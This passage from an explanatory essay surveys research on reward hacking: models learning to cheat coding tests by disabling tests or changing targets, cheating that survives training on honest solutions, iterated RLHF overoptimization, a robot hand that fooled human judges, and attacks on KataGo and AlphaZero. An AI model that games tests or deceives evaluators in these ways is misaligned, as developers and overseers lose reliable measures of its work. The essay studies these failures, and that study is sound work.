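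The effect varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after training on the exploits, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Two of the eight original models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, so models can acquire the fault without inheriting it.

Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of exploits in training sets of 2,000 solutions, using 5%, 10% and 20%. All three small models began cheating later with 5% than with the higher shares. One model's cheating rate reached about 80% regardless of the share. The other two models' rates levelled off at about 19% and 40% with the lowest share, and at 45% to 52% with the higher shares. The size of the training set and the amount of training stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the exploits in the data contributed to the cheating.

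The imitated data may also influence which exploit a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained on o4-mini's solutions, nearly always cheated by disabling the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. The 7B model seems to have copied its choice from o4-mini's solutions, but the two models differ in size, which could explain some of the difference.

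Cheating learned on the puzzles also carried over to ordinary programming benchmarks. An earlier post, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, had described this as one way a model might come to exploit an evaluator it had never trained against. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* (2025) reports a related result from 8,993 artificial tasks, in which models trained on exploits causing only minor harm became much more likely to use exploits on tasks where the harm was serious. So a model can learn a general tendency to exploit evaluators as well as particular tricks.

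### Can honest answers teach a model to cheat?

Even an evaluator that rejects every exploit may let something else through. For *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o-mini solve coding problems under instructions that encouraged it to exploit the tests, for example by treating the test inputs as special cases. They generated ten solutions per problem and kept only honest ones. A language model checked the results, and the researchers reviewed many of them by hand, removing two or three exploits that the model had missed. The final set had 146 examples.

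They then trained models on only these honest solutions, without the instructions that had encouraged cheating, a procedure that Azarbal calls re-contextualization. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o cheated more often afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated at high rates, cheated less. But all the models cheated more after this training than after training on the same kind of data with the original instructions left in.

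The likely explanation is the reasoning before each solution. The tests came up in about half of the examples, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. The filter checked only the final solution, so training also reinforced the habit of thinking about how to pass the tests. One reader suggested training on the solutions without the reasoning and expected most of the effect to disappear.

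Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output shows no visible sign of it. Researchers expect this mainly when both models started from the same base model. Here the data came from GPT-4o-mini but also affected other models, which suggests that subliminal learning was not the only cause. It could still have contributed to the effect on GPT-4o-mini.

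AlphaZero has no close equivalent, because its policy learns only how the search distributed its visits. A language model usually learns the reasoning as well as the answer, so it can inherit more than the evaluator's choices. The experiment is small, and its instructions deliberately encouraged cheating. But training data generated by a model that has already learned to exploit an evaluator might have a similar effect, even if developers first remove every successful exploit.

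### Refreshing the evaluator between rounds

Some safety researchers think these problems are manageable because developers can collect human judgments of the latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue, so the reward model doesn't have to withstand unlimited optimization. Any exploit the language model has found will appear among those answers, and the judges will mark it down. The reward model then only has to be accurate, on average, for the kind of answers the current model writes. On this view, a reward model that is easy to exploit makes training more expensive, because developers need new judgments more often, but not more dangerous.

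Gao and colleagues worked out what their curves would imply for this method. Suppose that the model covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each step, and that the coefficients remain the same. The gain from reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of refreshing the evaluator. If every round stops at its best point, k rounds give k times the gain of one round. Gao and colleagues expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds.

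Gains should shrink with each round even with a perfect evaluator, so a slowdown alone is not a sign of exploitation. If quality is normally distributed and each round exactly distills the best of 10 answers, the total gains after one, two and three rounds are 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 standard deviations. The later rounds add less because the model's answers have become more alike.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the method over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, again replaced the human judges. The language model had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxies had 70 million. In every round, the gold model compared pairs of the language model's latest answers to 1,000 instructions. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new proxy and optimized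 the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

Refreshing the proxy helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero as the model moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at the same distances. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also shrank with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth in every variant.

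Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all the rounds so far gave the best results. Some of this benefit comes from having more data. But using only the latest 1,000 comparisons also gave much better results than the first round, so judging the model's recent answers helps too.

The starting model for each round mattered just as much. In the most reliable version, Wolf and colleagues discarded the optimized language model after each round and started again from the original, keeping only the improved proxy. When they continued from the latest model, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though its proxies had trained on new judgments. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which leaves few different answers to select from during optimization. Starting from a blend of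 the original and latest models worked better, but runs that had over-optimized badly still did not recover.

So correcting the evaluator does not necessarily correct a policy that has already learned to exploit it. These runs were a harsh test, because each round lasted a fixed number of steps and often continued after the gold score had peaked. Proponents of refreshing the evaluator have in mind less optimization between refreshes. They could also point to the successful version, in which the exploits did not persist because each round restarted from a fresh model. But restarting loses what the policy learned in earlier rounds, and Wolf and colleagues note that this limits how far the optimization can go.

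A similar proposal came up in an online debate about the method. Developers would train a model against the current reward model, collect human judgments of the results, and use them to correct the reward model. They would then repeat the step from the last checkpoint and move on only once the judges approved, so the final model would never have trained on a reward for the wrong behaviour. This would take more human judgments than ordinary training, but the experiments with restarts suggest it could prevent much of the inherited exploitation.

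Critics in the same debate doubted that developers could collect judgments fast enough. If people have to see and correct nearly every exploit separately, the number of judgments needed could become enormous. The Go experiments lend weight to this concern, because attackers kept finding new attacks through nine rounds of attack and defense. Reward models may do better, because the language model is not trained to find new exploits after the developers stop. Proponents also expect larger models to learn more from each judgment, and the larger proxies in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues gave better results.

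All of these experiments also assume that the judge is never wrong, since the gold model's scores define quality. Human judges make mistakes, and collecting more of their judgments can't correct an exploit that fools them. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The same people watching more recordings from the same angle would have kept rewarding this behavior.

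## Is a policy safer without search at run time?

Once a policy has learned from search, its developers can let it act alone or keep searching with it. Acting alone is faster and uses less computation. Some safety researchers also expect it to be safer, because the system then doesn't search for high scores in each situation it faces. Others think this only moves the problem into training. The best evidence comes from Go programs, because researchers have tested the same network with anywhere from one visit to ten million.

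### The case for leaving search out

Conjecture distinguishes between direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer deals with each new situation x by looking for the action a with the highest score V:

action = the a that maximizes V(x, a)

An amortized optimizer does this work in advance. Training finds network weights θ that reproduce a large set of known solutions, and the finished network f gives its answer in one step:

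action = f(x; θ)

AlphaZero's tree search is a direct optimizer, and its policy alone is an amortized one.

More computation brings a direct optimizer closer to the highest score available, which can take its behaviour arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer instead gets closer to the solutions in its training data. Conjecture gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data contain only present-day speculation about what such a book might say, so a better model will mostly produce a better imitation of that speculation. On this view, if the data contain few dangerous actions, a larger and better-trained policy should be safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes badly to unfamiliar situations.

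Conjecture also expects such policies to improve predictably, because the average error of networks trained on data usually falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and computation. One reader asked why this would make mistakes in unfamiliar situations predictable, when the curves describe performance on familiar data. The objection seems right, since nobody could have told from KataGo's steadily improving results against ordinary opponents that it misjudged rings.

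A policy acting alone is also easier to test. An 800-visit search of one position takes roughly as much computation as testing the policy on 800 positions. The policy's test results also don't depend on a search budget, whereas a program that plays well with 800 visits may choose different moves with 8,000.

### Which training schemes invite exploitation?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, also favours imitation. It considers a main AI system that developers train or check with the help of other models, called helpers, such as reward models. FAR.AI subjectively rated five approaches by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit a helper's errors.

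| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit the helper | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, based on imitation | High | Low | Medium |
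| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The first two approaches get a high rating because training rewards the main system for whatever the helper scores highly. Imitation learning rewards it only for matching demonstrations, and the nearest thing to exploitation is overfitting to them, but the system then performs only about as well as the people who gave the demonstrations.

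Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal to overcome that limit. Developers start with a model that imitates people. In the amplification step, the model answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give those answers directly. They then repeat both steps. FAR.AI rates the incentive as low because the model has reason to avoid questions that its copies would get wrong. But it rates the ability as high because a model may know its own weaknesses well, and one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions.

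AlphaZero has the same two steps, with tree search as the amplification. However, the low rating for incentive doesn't carry over easily, because tree search looks for positions that its value estimate rates highly. Learning to imitate the search puts no pressure on the policy to exploit the evaluator, but the search that produced the training data was under that pressure.

For future work, the essay suggests distilling best-of-n selection into a model, as Sessa and colleagues later did. This approach has the same difficulty, because the model can inherit exploits from the selected answers.

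### The case against

A reader of Conjecture's essay made the objection in general terms. If a direct optimizer would find unwanted solutions, and some of these get into the training data, the amortized policy will learn to produce them. Developers would have to remove them from the data, which might be as hard as keeping the search from finding them. The data at least stay fixed while developers inspect them, but inspection only helps if someone can recognize a bad solution, and an overrated move in the middle of a Go game looks like any other move.

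Testing a policy before use has limits too. If a policy fails in one situation in a thousand, 3,000 randomly chosen tests still have a 5% chance of missing the fault. The average failure rate also matters little if an opponent can steer the policy into the situation where it fails. Go players had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, they were the first to exploit its weaknesses.

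A policy's fixed behaviour makes it easy to test but also easy to attack, because an attacker who runs a copy of its network can predict its moves exactly. Repeated testing is also a problem when developers adjust the training after each failed test, because this selects for systems that pass those particular tests, much as researchers can overfit to a test set.

Finally, developers seldom run a capable policy on its own. Conjecture points out that most planners start from the choices an amortized policy proposes, and expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mainly on amortized optimization. People also seem to work this way, acting mostly from habit and planning when a problem is new and difficult. One reader expected developers to build direct optimizers around language models, as AutoGPT does by running a model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task. Search added to a policy in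 this way starts from whatever the policy has learned, including choices copied from an earlier search.

### Does the way an agent decides matter more than its training?

Much of this disagreement goes back to the 2022 argument about agents that look for highly rated plans. Its proponents apply it only to how an agent makes decisions after training. Conjecture describes a similar idea in shard theory, an account of how training shapes an agent's values. According to shard theory, an agent trained on rewards doesn't have to pursue reward and may instead repeat and generalize the behaviour that earned it.

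The discussion of Conjecture's essay included arguments similar to the critics' reply that training may already have selected the plans an agent considers. One critic wrote that describing a system as a model of its training data does not make it harmless, because any behaviour can be described that way. The critic also expected developers to move towards systems that optimize more directly, because these are more useful. Another reader thought that language models must already do something close to search, since they imitate goal-directed people so well. A defender answered that training could have given the models rules of thumb that look goal-directed but involve no search.

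Each side seems right about a different kind of error. A policy that learned to play an overrated move will play it whether or not it searches at run time, so copied errors depend on the training. For example, the language models that Gao and colleagues trained against a reward model exploited it without comparing answers. Search at run time matters for errors that did not come up in training. It can find a new overrated option in a new situation, while a policy without learned search can choose one only by chance.

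### Go programs are harder to beat when they search

In the attacks, Go programs were easiest to exploit when the policy played alone, so run-time search does not mainly expose a program to its evaluator's errors.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) attacked AlphaZero by training an opponent against their own copy of the program. The more AlphaZero searched, the longer the opponent took to find an exploit. The table gives the KataGo results and the win rates that Wang and colleagues report from a later version of the AlphaZero work. One visit means that the policy plays without search.

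| Attack | Visits per move by the program under attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass attack on KataGo | 1 | 100% |
| Pass attack on KataGo | 8 | 15% |
| Pass attack, simulating KataGo's search | 8 | 88% |
| Pass attack, simulating KataGo's search | 16 | 8% |
| Cyclic attack on KataGo | 1 | 100% |
| Cyclic attack on KataGo | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic attack on KataGo | 1 million | 82% |
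| Cyclic attack on KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Attack on AlphaZero | 1 | 90% |
| Attack on AlphaZero | 800 | 65% |

Search quickly stopped the pass attack, which tricks KataGo into ending the game too early, but was much less effective against the cyclic attack, which captures a ring of stones. With ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The last two cyclic results come from only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance.

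More search may improve KataGo's judgment, but it also affects these figures by making KataGo harder to predict, because the attackers usually assume that it will play its policy's moves. At eight visits, the pass attack wins 15% of games, but 88% when the attacker simulates KataGo's search. Most of the initial drop therefore came from bad predictions, although at 16 visits even accurate predictions hardly help. Unlike the cyclic adversary, the pass adversary had also never trained against a KataGo that searches.

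Prediction matters in the cyclic attack too. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo searching with a million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. Simulating some of KataGo's search would have led it to the right move in all five positions. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate to 92%.

Some of the evidence avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues' simple scripts do not predict KataGo's moves. One script, which plays random moves around the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White against KataGo's unpatched policy. An earlier KataGo network, about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to an opponent that played random moves anywhere. With at least four visits, the strongest network had little trouble beating any of the scripts, and the earlier one became much harder to beat.

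The ten positions from lost games, described earlier, also test KataGo's judgment directly, and it solved more of them the longer it searched. Wang and colleagues examined six more positions in which the decisive mistake came only three moves before the capture. KataGo solved none of these with 5,000 visits and five with 500,000, and it needed 2.5 million to solve the sixth. So search improves KataGo's judgment, but it often takes a very large number of visits.

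Extra training did not make search unnecessary either. The networks that Tseng and colleagues hardened over nine rounds remained vulnerable at very low visit counts, even to the adversaries they had trained against. Search also increases the computation needed to develop an attack. When Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the final network, raising the network's search from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled that computation.

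### Why search can correct a value estimate

As in tic-tac-toe, a search that reaches the end of a Go game uses the true result instead of the value estimate. This explains why a few visits can defeat the pass attack, where the true result is only two passes away.

Suppose KataGo considers passing, and its network rates the resulting position at +0.99. On the next visit, the search tries a pass by the opponent. The game is over, and the rules score it −1. Since that is the opponent's best reply, later visits mostly repeat it. After one network evaluation and three true endings, the average for passing is

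(0.99 − 3) / 4 = −0.50

Any reasonable alternative now looks better. The example assumes that the policy leads the search to try the opponent's pass early, but it shows how quickly true results can outweigh a bad estimate.

In the cyclic attack, the true result is much further away, and averaging doesn't help because most positions the search reaches before the capture share the same error.

Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture in two sets of 25 lost games. The average was 6.4 moves for an early adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits, and 8.4 for the final adversary playing against ten million visits. If each player has ten plausible moves per turn, two extra moves multiply the number of possible lines by a hundred. Attackers can therefore adapt to a longer search by setting deeper traps, some of which KataGo missed even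 with a billion visits.

Search can fail even when a true ending is close. The exploit that Timbers and colleagues describe in their 2020 version also depends on scoring at the end of the game. AlphaZero's policy gave passing a very low probability, so the search rarely explored it until the board was almost full. The network then wrongly rated passing as a certain win, with a value of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, further search lowered the value to 0.23, but AlphaZero still passed because it chooses the most visited move, and the false estimate had already led the search to visit passing too many times.

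In chess, however, the opponent learned to exploit an AlphaZero network from early in training but not later ones. The opponent had started from random play and may never have won a game to learn from, so its failure against the later networks is only weak evidence that they were safe.

### When the policy steers the search away from the right move

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for board positions that mislead Go programs. They took positions from real games and added one or two meaningless stones, usually inside territory one side already controlled. They required an 800-simulation search to confirm that the stones barely changed either player's chances. An attack on the policy succeeded if the program chose a good move before the change and a clearly losing one afterwards.

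With two added stones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks playing without search. Against KataGo with 50 simulations, it succeeded in 58% of the games from AlphaGo Zero's self-play. Amateur players who checked the examples agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was obviously inferior. In one position, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead of capturing a much larger white group.

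Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, so the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just played a pointless move. An attacker who could force such moves would have easier ways to win. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how vulnerable KataGo is in real games, but it helps show how search fails.

In the example with the white group, the policy gave the right move such a low probability that 50 simulations were not enough to reveal how good it was. Lan and colleagues had to allow for the same problem in the search they used as a judge, so they made it evaluate the position after the move that had been best before the stones were added. This let them find mistakes even when the judge and the program under attack used the same network. So the network can sometimes evaluate the right move correctly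 even when the policy gives that move too low a probability for the search to try it.

The selection rule for AlphaGo Zero's search shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the policy gives nearly all its probability to one move, which has an average value of +0.2. Another move is winning, but the search has not tried it yet and counts its value as 0. With c = 1, the wait depends on the winning move's prior probability:

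| Prior probability of the winning move | Simulations before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 17 |
| 1% | about 580 |
| 0.1% | about 42,000 |

KataGo gives untried moves a different starting value, but a low prior delays them in much the same way.

A copied choice can therefore affect a new search even after the value estimate has improved. If training on earlier searches has reduced the policy's probability for the right move to 0.1%, a search of normal length won't find it. The search may recover quickly if that probability is still a few percent, as it did in the earlier example where lost games corrected an overrated move.

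### When does removing search protect?

The effect of removing search depends on what the policy has already learned and on whether the run-time evaluator can recognize the error. Take the earlier example in which one answer in a thousand contains a trick that a reward model scores above everything else. Five rounds of distilling best-of-4 selection raise its share to 64%. The table shows how often each model would give an answer with the trick, alone or with another best-of-4 selection at run time:

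| Model | Alone | Best of 4, evaluator fooled by the trick | Best of 4, evaluator that rejects the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 0.4% | almost never |
| After five rounds of distillation | 64% | 98% | 17% |

If the trick fools the evaluator, removing selection helps both models, but the distilled model still uses the trick most of the time. If the evaluator is reliable, selection corrects much of what the distilled model inherited, so removing it would be a mistake. In the remaining 17% of cases, all four answers contain the trick, so even a perfect evaluator cannot choose one without it.

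Removing search therefore protects most when the run-time evaluator is a learned score that nothing corrects, the search would compare many options or unfamiliar ones, and the policy's training data came from a more reliable source than that evaluator. A language model trained on checked solutions would meet these conditions if its developers were considering using a fixed reward model to pick the best of 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that selecting from that many could make its answers worse.

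Removing search leaves the policy's mistakes uncorrected when the search could have reached results that the evaluator doesn't control, such as the end of a game or a test that the model can't alter. In chess puzzles, for example, Leela's policy missed winning moves that its training search would usually have found. Search can also help with a learned evaluator if the evaluator's training was sound. In the shelf-packing experiments by Saha and colleagues, the robot succeeded much more often when it used a value estimate trained on simulated outcomes to choose among the policy's proposals.

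Robot planners with learned world models fall in between, because the predicted rewards and the value estimate can both be wrong, but the predicted rewards come from a model trained on real experience. Looking a few steps ahead also makes the planner depend less on the value estimate. A policy trained to choose whatever action the estimate rates highest would lose this protection.

A program without look-ahead can still select moves for their high scores. The one built on the chess transformer, for example, compares the predicted values of all legal moves. Only a policy that outputs its move directly, as AlphaZero's does, avoids comparing values at run time, unless the network has learned to compare them internally.
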